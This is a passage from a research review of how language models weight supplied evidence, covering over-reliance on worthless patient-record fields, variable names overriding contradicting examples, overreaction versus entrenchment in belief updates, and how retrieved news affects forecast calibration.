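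A reliance of 20-odd points was therefore far too much in one condition and about right in another. Auditors who tested only the condition in the last row of the table would find DeepSeek and Sonnet well calibrated, while testing only the first row would lead them to conclude that both models overweight group-linked fields. They would have to compare conditions to see that the weight hardly depends on the evidence.

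Accuracy doesn't show this either. Qwen ranked 38% of pairs wrongly when the fields were worthless and 23% when they were highly predictive. Most of that improvement came from the true ranking moving closer to the choices Qwen already made, rather than from learning. When Wu and Xiao scored Qwen's choices from the first condition against the true ranking in the last, those choices accounted for 12 of the 15 points of improvement.

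A model that simply favours the patient with the larger numbers would show this steady reliance, because the numbers look much the same whatever they predict. The error rates fit this explanation. When the prompt gave no examples but stated that higher values mean greater severity, the four models ranked 34% to 36% of pairs wrongly. With 80 examples instead of that statement, they did about as well, ranking 30% to 38% wrongly. The regression's error rate was 2%, and guessing would give 50%.

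The models can ignore a field when the prompt gives them the scoring rule. In a smaller version of the task with six fields, Wu and Xiao stated the rule and its weights in the prompt. Sonnet then made almost no errors, and its reliance on the worthless fields was exactly zero. So Sonnet's difficulty, at least in this task, was working out from examples which fields to ignore.

### Scales, codes and names

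If models treat larger numbers as a sign of greater need, they should rely on a field less when its values don't look like a scale. Wu and Xiao tested this with group-linked fields that were again worthless for the prediction, dividing each into four bands. One version of the prompt labeled the bands level 1 to level 4, and the other used arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, since a model could learn what each code meant from the 80 examples.

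| Model | Reliance, ordered labels | Reliance, arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on ordered labels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. GPT's figures are averages of two runs that differed considerably. Apparent order cannot fully explain the reliance, since Qwen's reliance on the codes was still 10 points.

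Field names also affected how much the models relied on the fields. In the tests above, the group-linked fields had neutral medical names, such as "inflammation composite". When Wu and Xiao gave the same numbers social names, such as "community health index", reliance on worthless fields in prompts without examples fell by 21 points for Sonnet, 15 for GPT, 9 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. Some of this drop reflects a sensible reading of the names, because a high community health index suggests less need for treatment. The models may also have learned in training to be careful with social information about people.

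This apparent caution can be a mistake. When the fields did predict risk, the correct reliance was 10 points. Without examples, Sonnet's reliance was 17 points under the neutral names and about zero under the social ones, so it used identical numbers too much or too little depending on their names. Adding 80 examples mostly removed the difference between the names for Sonnet and GPT, but moved reliance in the wrong direction. When the fields did not predict risk, Sonnet's reliance under the social names rose from −1 to 19 points, although the correct reliance was zero.

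Even worthless fields can correlate with risk by chance in a sample of 80, which may have misled Sonnet, so Wu and Xiao constructed examples in which the correlation was exactly zero. Sonnet's reliance was still 22 points with neutral names and 16 with social ones. They then raised the correlation to 0.4 while ensuring that the group-linked fields added almost no information to the other eight. The regression's reliance rose to only 1 point, while Sonnet's rose to 34 with neutral names. Sonnet seems to have responded to the correlation without discounting information already in the other fields. Yet in the earlier test, where the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.49 as the fields became more predictive, Sonnet's reliance hardly changed, so no simple rule seems to describe how it used the examples.

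### A test with hospital records

For a more realistic test, Wu and Xiao took records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals and asked Sonnet which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The prompt gave nine clinical facts, the patient's insurer and the source of the admission, but not the patient's race. At first, they made the insurer and the admission source irrelevant to the risk scores, and replaced them with values typical of patients of another race. Sonnet's choices changed by 0.2 points on average, so it showed no sign of overweighting. But the test was weak, because the replacement left both fields unchanged for about two-thirds of the patients.

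They then changed one patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. This time they made Medicaid coverage raise the risk score by enough to justify a 10-point change in choices. Sonnet's choices changed by 40 points (95% interval 38 to 43).

That looks like a fourfold overreaction, but a choice between two patients depends only on the relative weights of the inputs. Suppose a model picks the first patient whenever

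a × (difference in clinical facts) + b × (difference in insurer)

is positive. Halving a has the same effect on its choices as doubling b. Sonnet may have given Medicaid too much weight, or it may have made too little use of the nine clinical facts, which would leave the insurer to decide more cases. The test with worthless fields doesn't have this ambiguity, because b should be zero there whatever a is.

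It is also unclear whether Sonnet's treatment of Medicaid came from the examples or from its training. Finding out would have required making the same change of insurer when Medicaid had no effect on the scores. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

### When names help

*Robustness is Important* (2025) lists variable names and the order of rows and columns among the details that should make no difference when a language model fits data, but finds that they change the predictions. Row order is irrelevant, but a variable's name often contains useful information. For example, knowing which column is a concrete beam's depth would help someone predict the beam's strength from five examples.

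*Variable names provide priors* measured how useful such information is. It gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B numerical prediction problems from 20 datasets, on subjects ranging from soil strength to bicycle hire. It scored the predictions with R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

With five examples and no names, the median R² was 0.003. Adding the names raised it to 0.346 and helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Three leading machine-learning methods given the same five examples scored between −0.07 and 0.02. With 100 examples, the gain from names shrank to 0.04, as expected if the models relied less on the names once they had better evidence.

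Wrong column names did surprisingly little damage. Attaching each name to the wrong column removed most of the gain, leaving 0.046. Names from an unrelated field gave results 0.063 worse than no names, though a paired comparison found no clear difference between the two. If the models had relied on names regardless of whether they fit the data, misleading names should have made predictions much worse.

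The models were already using the names, and telling them to treat the names as informative raised the median R² by only 0.014. A longer instruction to also consider causal relationships between the columns raised it by less than 0.001.

### When examples contradict the names

In those datasets, the correct names and the examples point to the same answer, so good predictions don't show how much weight the model gave each. *Variable names provide priors* therefore introduces 25 tasks built from textbook formulas in which two inputs have different roles.

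In one task, a model had to predict how far a beam bends under a load. Depth affects bending much more than width does, so a beam 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends four times as far as one 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep. In every example the width equalled the depth, which hid their separate effects. The test beams had unequal sides, and the model could work out which side mattered more only from the names of the two dimensions.

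The researchers scored each pair of predictions by comparing their ratio with the one in the formula, on a logarithmic scale. In the beam task, a ratio of 4 scores +1, equal predictions score 0, and a ratio of one quarter, the result of confusing width with depth, scores −1. The models generally weighted the inputs according to their names. Swapping the two names moved the score in the expected direction in 92% of comparisons, and the median score was zero with neutral descriptions.

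In 12 of the tasks, the researchers then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. The numbers in these examples came from the formula with the two inputs swapped, as if someone had mislabelled the columns. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24. Without names, the same examples brought it to −0.86, close to the full reversal. When the names were present, knowledge from training had kept the predictions from following the examples as closely.

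To express how strongly it did so, the researchers defined the prior weight:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

The denominator is the distance between the unnamed score and +1, the score for following the names completely. The prior weight is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples. For the scores just given, it is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33. The prior weight averaged 0.43 over prompts with one to five contradicting examples, but it varied greatly from task to task.

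| Task | Score with names, five contradicting examples | Score without names, same examples | Average prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear strength of soil | 1.00 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| Radioactive activity | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.87 |
| Bending of a beam | −0.70 | −0.93 | 0.29 |
| Equivalent bending moment of a shaft | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.17 |

In the soil task, the models usually ignored all five examples, although they could interpret the same examples without the names. In the shaft task, a single contradicting example lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.08.

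The models differed just as much, with prior weights of 0.81 for Gemini, 0.75 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT, 0.29 for Qwen and 0.04 for DeepSeek. Neither extreme is best in general. In prompts where only the names could determine the answer, Gemini's error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%, but Gemini was also among the slowest to stop relying on the names when they were wrong.

As the first section mentioned, a Bayesian formula described four of the models well, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. In the formula, names change only the starting belief, and each example has the same force with or without them. DeepSeek's predictions moved towards the contradicting examples faster when it had the names, which the formula doesn't allow for. (A formal test of fit did not reject the formula even for DeepSeek, so the departure shows mainly in how badly the formula predicted its later answers.)

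A model's answers can fit a Bayesian formula even if the model gives the evidence the wrong weight. The researchers used the models' own behaviour to estimate how strongly each example counted. In prompts without names, one contradicting example multiplied the odds of the reversed relation by about 1.6 for GPT, which responded most strongly, and by 1.07 for DeepSeek.

Anyone who knew the formula should have given the examples far more weight than that. The examples were calculated exactly, and in each one that contradicted the names, the reversed formula gave a result at least 25% away from the original's. A single example was enough to reveal the switched labels. A careful reader might suspect a typing error in one row, but five rows that all fit the reversed formula leave little doubt. The models that kept following the names gave too little weight to the supplied information and too much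 to their knowledge from training.

### Why some weights adapt and others don't

Evidence hardly changed how models weighted inputs in the patient test, but it did change their weighting, slowly, in the formula tasks. The models were different, but differences between the tasks probably matter more. The formula tasks had two inputs, no noise and only two plausible relations between the inputs, so a contradicting example was easy to recognize. The patient test had twelve fields and noisy scores, so a model had to compare many rows at once to tell that a field was worthless.

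Other results fit the idea that models adapt better when the pattern is easier to find. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar functions with up to four inputs. Their errors were generally close to those of the reference learner, Gaussian-process regression, a flexible statistical method for fitting curves. When Wu and Xiao used six fields instead of twelve, GPT's error fell from 33% to 9%, and its reliance on worthless fields fell from 29 points to 7. Part of that drop is automatic, because the smaller version has only two group-linked fields to change instead of four.

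Their version with eighteen fields gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers kept the number of worthless fields at six and made the useful fields overlap, so that several reflected the same underlying condition. The ranking became easier, and every model relied less on the worthless fields.

| Model | Error, separate clues | Error, overlapping clues | Reliance, separate clues | Reliance, overlapping clues |
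|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 39% | 27% | 23 | −2 |
| DeepSeek | 40% | 29% | 21 | 14 |
| Qwen | 43% | 24% | 24 | 16 |
| GPT | 43% | 20% | 27 | 12 |

However, error and reliance don't always change together. In another comparison, Wu and Xiao changed only the structure of the examples, and Sonnet's reliance fell from 10 points to −8 while its error stayed at about 26%.

Real records often contain overlapping clues. Five of the seven public medical datasets that Wu and Xiao examined had overlap within the range they tested. This may help explain why the models in *Variable names provide priors* learned so much more from examples, reaching a median R² of 0.83 on real datasets with 100 examples and no variable names. Tests on simulated patients with separate clues may therefore understate how well models weight inputs in typical records.

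## Do models overreact to new data or cling to what they already believe?

Wu and Xiao's models overreacted to supplied information by giving worthless fields too much weight. In the soil and beam tasks, some models did the opposite and kept following variable names that every example contradicted, a fault researchers call entrenchment. Outside such artificial tasks, nobody knows exactly how much a new fact should change a forecast, so researchers need a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

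One such test uses the fact that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60%, but expects to say 70% after the next weather report, already has reason to say 70%. They may expect the report to change their forecast a lot, but the possible rises and falls have to balance on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

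In this research, a model's "belief" is the probability that it states or that its behaviour implies.

### Measuring swings and drift

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) quantify this property in *Martingale Score*. They collect many beliefs and fit a straight line to the next change in each belief against its current level. The slope is the Martingale score, which is zero on average for a rational forecaster.

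Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions. The first piece of evidence justifies a belief of 60% on half of them and 40% on the rest, but the model jumps to 90% and 10%. After more evidence, the 90% beliefs fall by 30 points to 60%, and the 10% beliefs rise by 30 points to 40%. The score is the slope of these changes against the earlier beliefs, which is −60/80, or −0.75. A negative score is a sign of overreaction. If beliefs of 70% had instead tended to rise to 75%, and beliefs of 30% to fall to 25%, the score would be 10/40, or +0.25. A positive score is a sign of entrenchment, because beliefs keep moving in the direction they already leaned.

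The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed another measure in 2021, the excess-movement statistic. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a belief p, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. A belief that goes from 50% to 90% and back to 60% gives

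movement = 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25

reduction in uncertainty = 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01

excess movement = 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24

If the belief had gone straight from 50% to 60%, both quantities would be 0.01 and the excess would be zero. A rational forecaster sometimes receives strong evidence on one side and then on the other, so detecting a fault requires averaging the excess over many cases rather than looking at a single swing.

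### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models searched seven datasets of published results for the best candidate, such as the mix of ingredients that gives a chemical reaction its highest yield. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of 3 to 10 experiments. The researchers looked up the results and added them to the prompt.

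Three versions of the prompt varied how much the models' prior knowledge could help. One gave full chemical names and properties. Another mostly replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the properties. The last removed all the chemistry and presented the options as unrelated words, such as "Lamborghini" or "birch".

Compared with the version without chemistry, prior knowledge helped about as much as one batch of data. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the true benefit could be zero. Prior knowledge sometimes did harm. For example, the name of one protein, TrpB, led GPT-5.4 to choose too many aromatic amino acids, which on average made that protein worse.

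To measure the models' beliefs, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning the models wrote before each choice. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. They left out one dataset, on metal catalysts, because beliefs were too hard to define there.

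Both measures showed overreaction at every step in all three versions of the prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. A large first move can be reasonable, because the first results often carry the most information, but the movement also exceeded the reduction in uncertainty. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first batch of results overwrites most of a model's prior belief.

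The conclusion depends on how accurately the judge infers the models' beliefs. The judge's probabilities were clearly overconfident compared with the true results, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge or the models caused this. Beliefs inferred from choices can be wrong for a different reason: a model that tries something new just to explore will seem to have changed its beliefs. The judge's estimates and the beliefs inferred from choices still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

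The averages can also hide exceptions. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ingredient. That looks more like clinging to a prior belief than overreacting to new data, although a model that never tries an ingredient gets no evidence in its favour.

### Why measurement noise looks like overreaction

Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but the judge misreads it as 70% in one round and reads it correctly in the next. The recorded belief rises and then falls back, just as it would if the model had overreacted and corrected itself. Random reading errors therefore make even a rational agent appear to overreact.

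Akke and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly, then adding random errors of about the size they had estimated for the judge. The errors made the agent clearly appear to overreact, with a Martingale score of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024.

The researchers correct the score by using the belief from one round earlier in place of the current belief. The error in that earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the next change, so it no longer creates a false slope. For excess movement, they estimate the noise from how much consecutive changes cancel out, then subtract it. With these corrections, the simulated agent scored 0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

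The correction for movement removes some real overreaction along with the noise, because genuine swings also cancel out. But both corrections depend on the judge's errors being unrelated from round to round. If errors tend to persist partly into the next round, some false overreaction remains.

### Taking past results out of the prompt

The models also tended to choose candidates close to those already listed in the prompt, a tendency Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. The models mentioned exploring in their written reasoning in 92% of cases, but they rarely chose the candidates about which the data provided the least information. A one-sentence instruction to explore made no difference.

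To test whether the list of past results caused this, the researchers removed it. The models could still use a statistical program that learned from the results and suggested candidates. Without the list, the models chose uncertain candidates about as often as a standard search method that deliberately tries them, and their choices better matched their stated intention to explore. Performance improved on some datasets and worsened on others, with no clear difference overall.

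This comparison measures where the models searched, not how far their beliefs moved, so it doesn't show that the list causes overreaction. The researchers also had to switch off the program's filters. With filters but no list, the models relied too much on prior knowledge. They applied the same preferences every round because they couldn't see what they had already excluded.

An earlier result seems to conflict with the idea that models overreact. Gupta, Hartford and Liu reported in 2025 that models did no worse at such searches when the experimental results were randomly shuffled, which suggests that the models ignored the results. Akke and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, and that a model that stays close to those candidates will search in much the same places whatever the results. That could explain the finding, but it also implies that the choice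 of experiments listed can strongly influence a model while their results influence it much less.

### Entrenchment during a model's own reasoning

A study by He and colleagues found the opposite fault in six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model estimated the belief expressed at each step.

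The Martingale score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts 10 points higher gains 1 point more at the next step, and the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Asking the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

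Measurement noise can't explain these results, because it pushes the score down. If the judge made random errors, the true scores were probably higher.

A positive score could still come from sound reasoning, because a model whose opening statement is more cautious than its knowledge justifies should become more extreme in the same direction with further thought. For future events, the accuracy data are evidence against this explanation. Combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores just below 0.25, slightly better than always saying 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse than always saying 50%. However, this is a correlation between experimental conditions, and the study found no such link for conference papers.

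The main difference from the chemistry experiments is that the models received no new facts while they reasoned. He and colleagues say they studied only how models handle their own reasoning, and that responses to outside evidence remain to be tested. Both studies can therefore be right. In a variant where two copies of a model debated a future event, the score was slightly negative in 12 of 18 cases and never clearly different from zero. The opposing arguments may have prevented the drift, but these estimates were also less precise.

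### Weak and strong evidence

A few noisy results from a huge range of possible experiments are weak evidence, and people overreact to weak evidence too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random, and participants saw a card from it and estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. If diamonds make up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, seeing a diamond makes the first deck 55% likely.

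The researchers varied this percentage and fitted a formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength is the logarithm of the odds, so 55% has a strength of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Weight is perceived strength divided by true strength, and a rational person's weight is 1. The table shows values calculated from the formula.

| Correct answer | Typical answer | Weight on the card |
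|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

People reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, with the switch at about 64%. Most earlier experiments had used stronger signals, which helps explain why psychologists had mainly found conservatism. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a signal is and treat it as closer to average strength than it is. Prices in sports betting and stock options similarly moved too much long before the outcome, when news is weak evidence about it, and too little near the end.

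A newer experiment with people, *Fooling Yourself* (2026), also found overreaction. In its urn task, participants whose answers were broadly Bayesian gave the evidence about twice the correct weight.

Akke and colleagues say that language models reproduce the human pattern, citing *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026). One experiment in that study is a good test of overreaction. Models saw a chart of numbers and forecast the next ones. Each number was a fixed fraction of the previous number plus random noise, so that fraction was the correct weight for the latest number. For example, if the fraction was 0.2 and the latest number was 10, the forecast for the next number should be 2.

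GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the latest number too much weight, and the excess was largest where the correct weight was lowest. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead but overreacted when forecasting five steps ahead. They also did worse one step ahead when told what kind of formula had generated the numbers, which doesn't happen with people. These results support the claim that models, like people, overreact to weak evidence, but they don't show the other half of the human pattern, too little reaction to strong evidence.

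Other studies suggest that models sometimes make too little use of new data. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked models to find which of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, when the other three did so 50% of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering were right 40 percentage points more often in games that allowed 15 presses than in games that allowed 2. Models that had to answer immediately gained only about 3 points, so they were hardly using the additional evidence. In event forecasting, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models given near-certain market prices often made forecasts well short of certainty.

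### Opinions, opponents and long conversations

The same model can do both. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last answer from the others. For example, a model that starts at 40% and says the evidence is twice as likely if the outcome occurs should move to 57%. Models moved further than their own numbers implied in some cases and not far enough in others.

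The researchers then added the user's opinion. This shifted GPT-4o mini's log odds by an average of 0.40, enough to take a belief of 50% to about 60%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.15, enough to reach about 54%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from a third party. The user's opinion increased errors where a model had already moved too far and reduced them where it hadn't moved far enough. This is mostly arithmetic, because the comparison included only cases in which the opinion pushed the model further in the same direction.

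Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models were more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they could see that they had given it. But they gave much more weight to advice that contradicted the answer than to advice that agreed with it.

Models may also start to underreact as an interaction gets longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. Each type chose its moves with known probabilities, so Bayes' rule determined how far each move should shift a player's belief about the opponent's type. The researchers used simple statistical tools to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.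 The opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to read from the model's internal activity, which suggests that it represented the middle of the game less clearly.

In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the order of the evidence changed how often models convicted, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found that models playing households or company heads gave each piece of economic information less weight when several arrived together, though some reduction is sensible if the pieces overlap.

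### When to expect each fault

Models may be poor at judging how strong evidence is, which would explain many of these results. A forecaster who gives all evidence a similar weight will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Wu and Xiao's patient test fits this account, because reliance on the group-linked fields hardly changed as those fields went from worthless to useful. The soil and beam tasks also fit, because exact examples should have been decisive but often weren't.

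According to that account, models are most likely to overreact when a prompt contains a few noisy figures, and most likely to underreact when the evidence is decisive or has built up over many steps. The effect of signal strength is well established in people, because Augenblick and colleagues controlled signal strength precisely and another group has confirmed many of their results. The evidence for language models is weaker because it combines experiments that use different models, tasks and measures of belief.

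Entrenchment during reasoning needs a different explanation, since the model receives no new evidence to misjudge. The arrival of new data may explain why He and colleagues' results differ from those of Akke and colleagues, but this is less certain, because the chemistry experiments used newer models and the two sets of tasks had little in common. A direct test would give the same models the same questions, with new facts between the reasoning steps in one condition and none in the other.

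## Does adding news or background text improve forecasts?

Adding information to a prompt isn't inherently harmful, since the strongest AI forecasters search for information before they answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on standard questions, such as which party will win an election. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

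Results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for future events, suggest the same. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection forcefully, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

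In a more direct comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August.

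None of this shows how much searching contributed, because the top systems also combine several models and correct their answers in other ways. To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without the added information.

### From search queries to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a typical design for a forecaster with retrieval (an automatic search for documents that the system then places in the prompt). It follows one that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. For each question:

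1. The model writes five search queries, and the system adds the question itself as a sixth.
2. Search software finds the 20 news articles closest in meaning to these queries, from the 60 days before the forecast date.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The system keeps up to ten articles that score at least 4.
4. The model summarises them in bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a probability five times, and the system takes the median.

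Stronger systems add more steps to this. The top ForecastBench entry in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, filters articles by recency, and has another model analyse the reasoning of several forecasting models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical correction at the end to counter the models' biases. A good score from such a system therefore doesn't mean that the underlying model weights news well.

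Researchers often test these systems on past events, so a search can return an article written after the event that contains the answer. The publication dates given on web pages are not a reliable way to exclude such articles. In Lu and Zhang's collection of 17.4 million articles, these dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so they relied on the date when a web crawler had saved each page. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters, describes one system that scored slightly better than superforecasters on past questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers had found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. The difference in scores is so small that a few leaked answers could be enough to reverse it.

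### Ten news snippets per question

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 on each of six topics. The events took place in roughly the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

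| Model | Correct answers without news | Correct answers with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |

These totals are calculated from the published percentages for each topic. News helped the newest model and hurt the other three, but differences of three to six questions out of 150 could be chance. The overall effect of the snippets was close to zero.

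The effect was larger on some topics. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology, and rose from 47% to 59% on finance. Each topic had only 25 questions, and every model answered the same ones, so a few misleading snippets could have affected all four.

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, which should be more informative than counts of correct answers, but the calculation seems to be wrong. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitical questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40. That score is impossible if its probabilities agreed with its answers, because each correct answer would then score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, making the worst possible average (22 × 0.25 + 3) / 25, or 0.34. The model had to answer YES or NO and give a confidence between 0 and 1. Most likely, the scoring treated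 confidence in NO as the probability of YES, so an answer of NO with 85% confidence would count as an 85% probability of YES.

From the models' written reasoning, Karkar and Chopra identify three kinds of error.

Recency bias means giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer trends. Without news, a model predicted that the S&P 500 share index would stall near 6000 and not be above 6050 on 13 June. With snippets about "record highs" and analysts' raised targets, it predicted that the index would be above 6050, with a confidence of 0.54, and was wrong. This is a weak example, because an event with a 54% chance often fails to happen.

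Rumour overweighting, as the researchers call it, is more convincing. A model without news was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it switched to predicting that they would, with 65% confidence. The headlines were relevant, but they described something officials might do, while the question was whether they would do it by the deadline.

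Definition drift is a different fault, in which the model misreads what the question is about. One question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications then, and was right. When the search returned snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model answered as if the question were about that show. Giving those snippets less weight would have helped, but the basic error was the misreading.

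The paper doesn't report how often each error occurred, or how often a snippet turned a wrong answer into a right one. There was also some leakage, because the search sometimes returned articles from after the cutoff. The researchers removed those they found but warn that such articles can slip through. Any that remained would have made news look more useful than it was, so leakage could explain part of the gains on finance and sports, but not the losses on entertainment and technology.

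### Better ranking, worse probabilities

Lu and Zhang's results show more clearly what goes wrong. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, with genuine news on 500 ForecastBench questions, more than three times as many. Only 15% of the events happened.

One of their measures is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

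| Forecaster | AUC | Average forecast | Brier score | Part from constant error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.707 | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 0.722 | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.719 | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 0.750 | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| Always 15% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

News made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it made their probabilities less accurate. With news, Qwen scored 0.250, the same as always predicting 50%.

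Ranking and accuracy can diverge like this because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. For example, if four events have forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% and only the last happens, the ranking is perfect and the Brier score is 0.075. Adding 30 percentage points to every forecast leaves the ranking perfect but worsens the Brier score to 0.195.

The constant error in the table comes from a standard identity:

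Brier score = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of the errors

For Qwen, the first term is (0.33 − 0.15)², or 0.032, without news and (0.49 − 0.15)², or 0.116, with news. This increase of 0.083 accounts for about nine-tenths of the rise in Qwen's Brier score. For Hermes, the increase in the first term accounts for the entire rise. As with GPT and Gemini in the climate survey, most of the loss in accuracy came from a shift in the general level of the predictions.

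But even with the shift subtracted, the news would help little. Qwen's remaining error is still slightly higher with news than without, and Hermes's is only slightly lower.

Without news, Qwen's remainder is 0.127, the same as for a forecaster who gives every event a 15% chance, even though Qwen could partly tell which events were more likely. The variance of the errors equals the variance of the outcomes plus that of the forecasts, minus twice their covariance. When the errors and outcomes have equal variance, as they do here, the covariance must be half the variance of the forecasts, which makes the calibration slope 0.5. Before Qwen read any news, its forecasts were therefore about twice as spread out as its knowledge justified, and probably a little more so afterwards.

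### Why more articles meant higher forecasts

Average forecasts rose with the number of articles the model read, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. This alone proves little, because questions that attract more coverage may differ from the rest. Lu and Zhang also ran a control that kept the questions the same and added five neutral articles to each, which a language model had written to cover the subject in a balanced way.

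The average forecast still rose, by 3.6 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Hermes, and both models' Brier scores got worse by more than 0.02. Repeating a forecast also changed it by about 6 points, but in either direction. Those changes should mostly cancel out over 500 questions.

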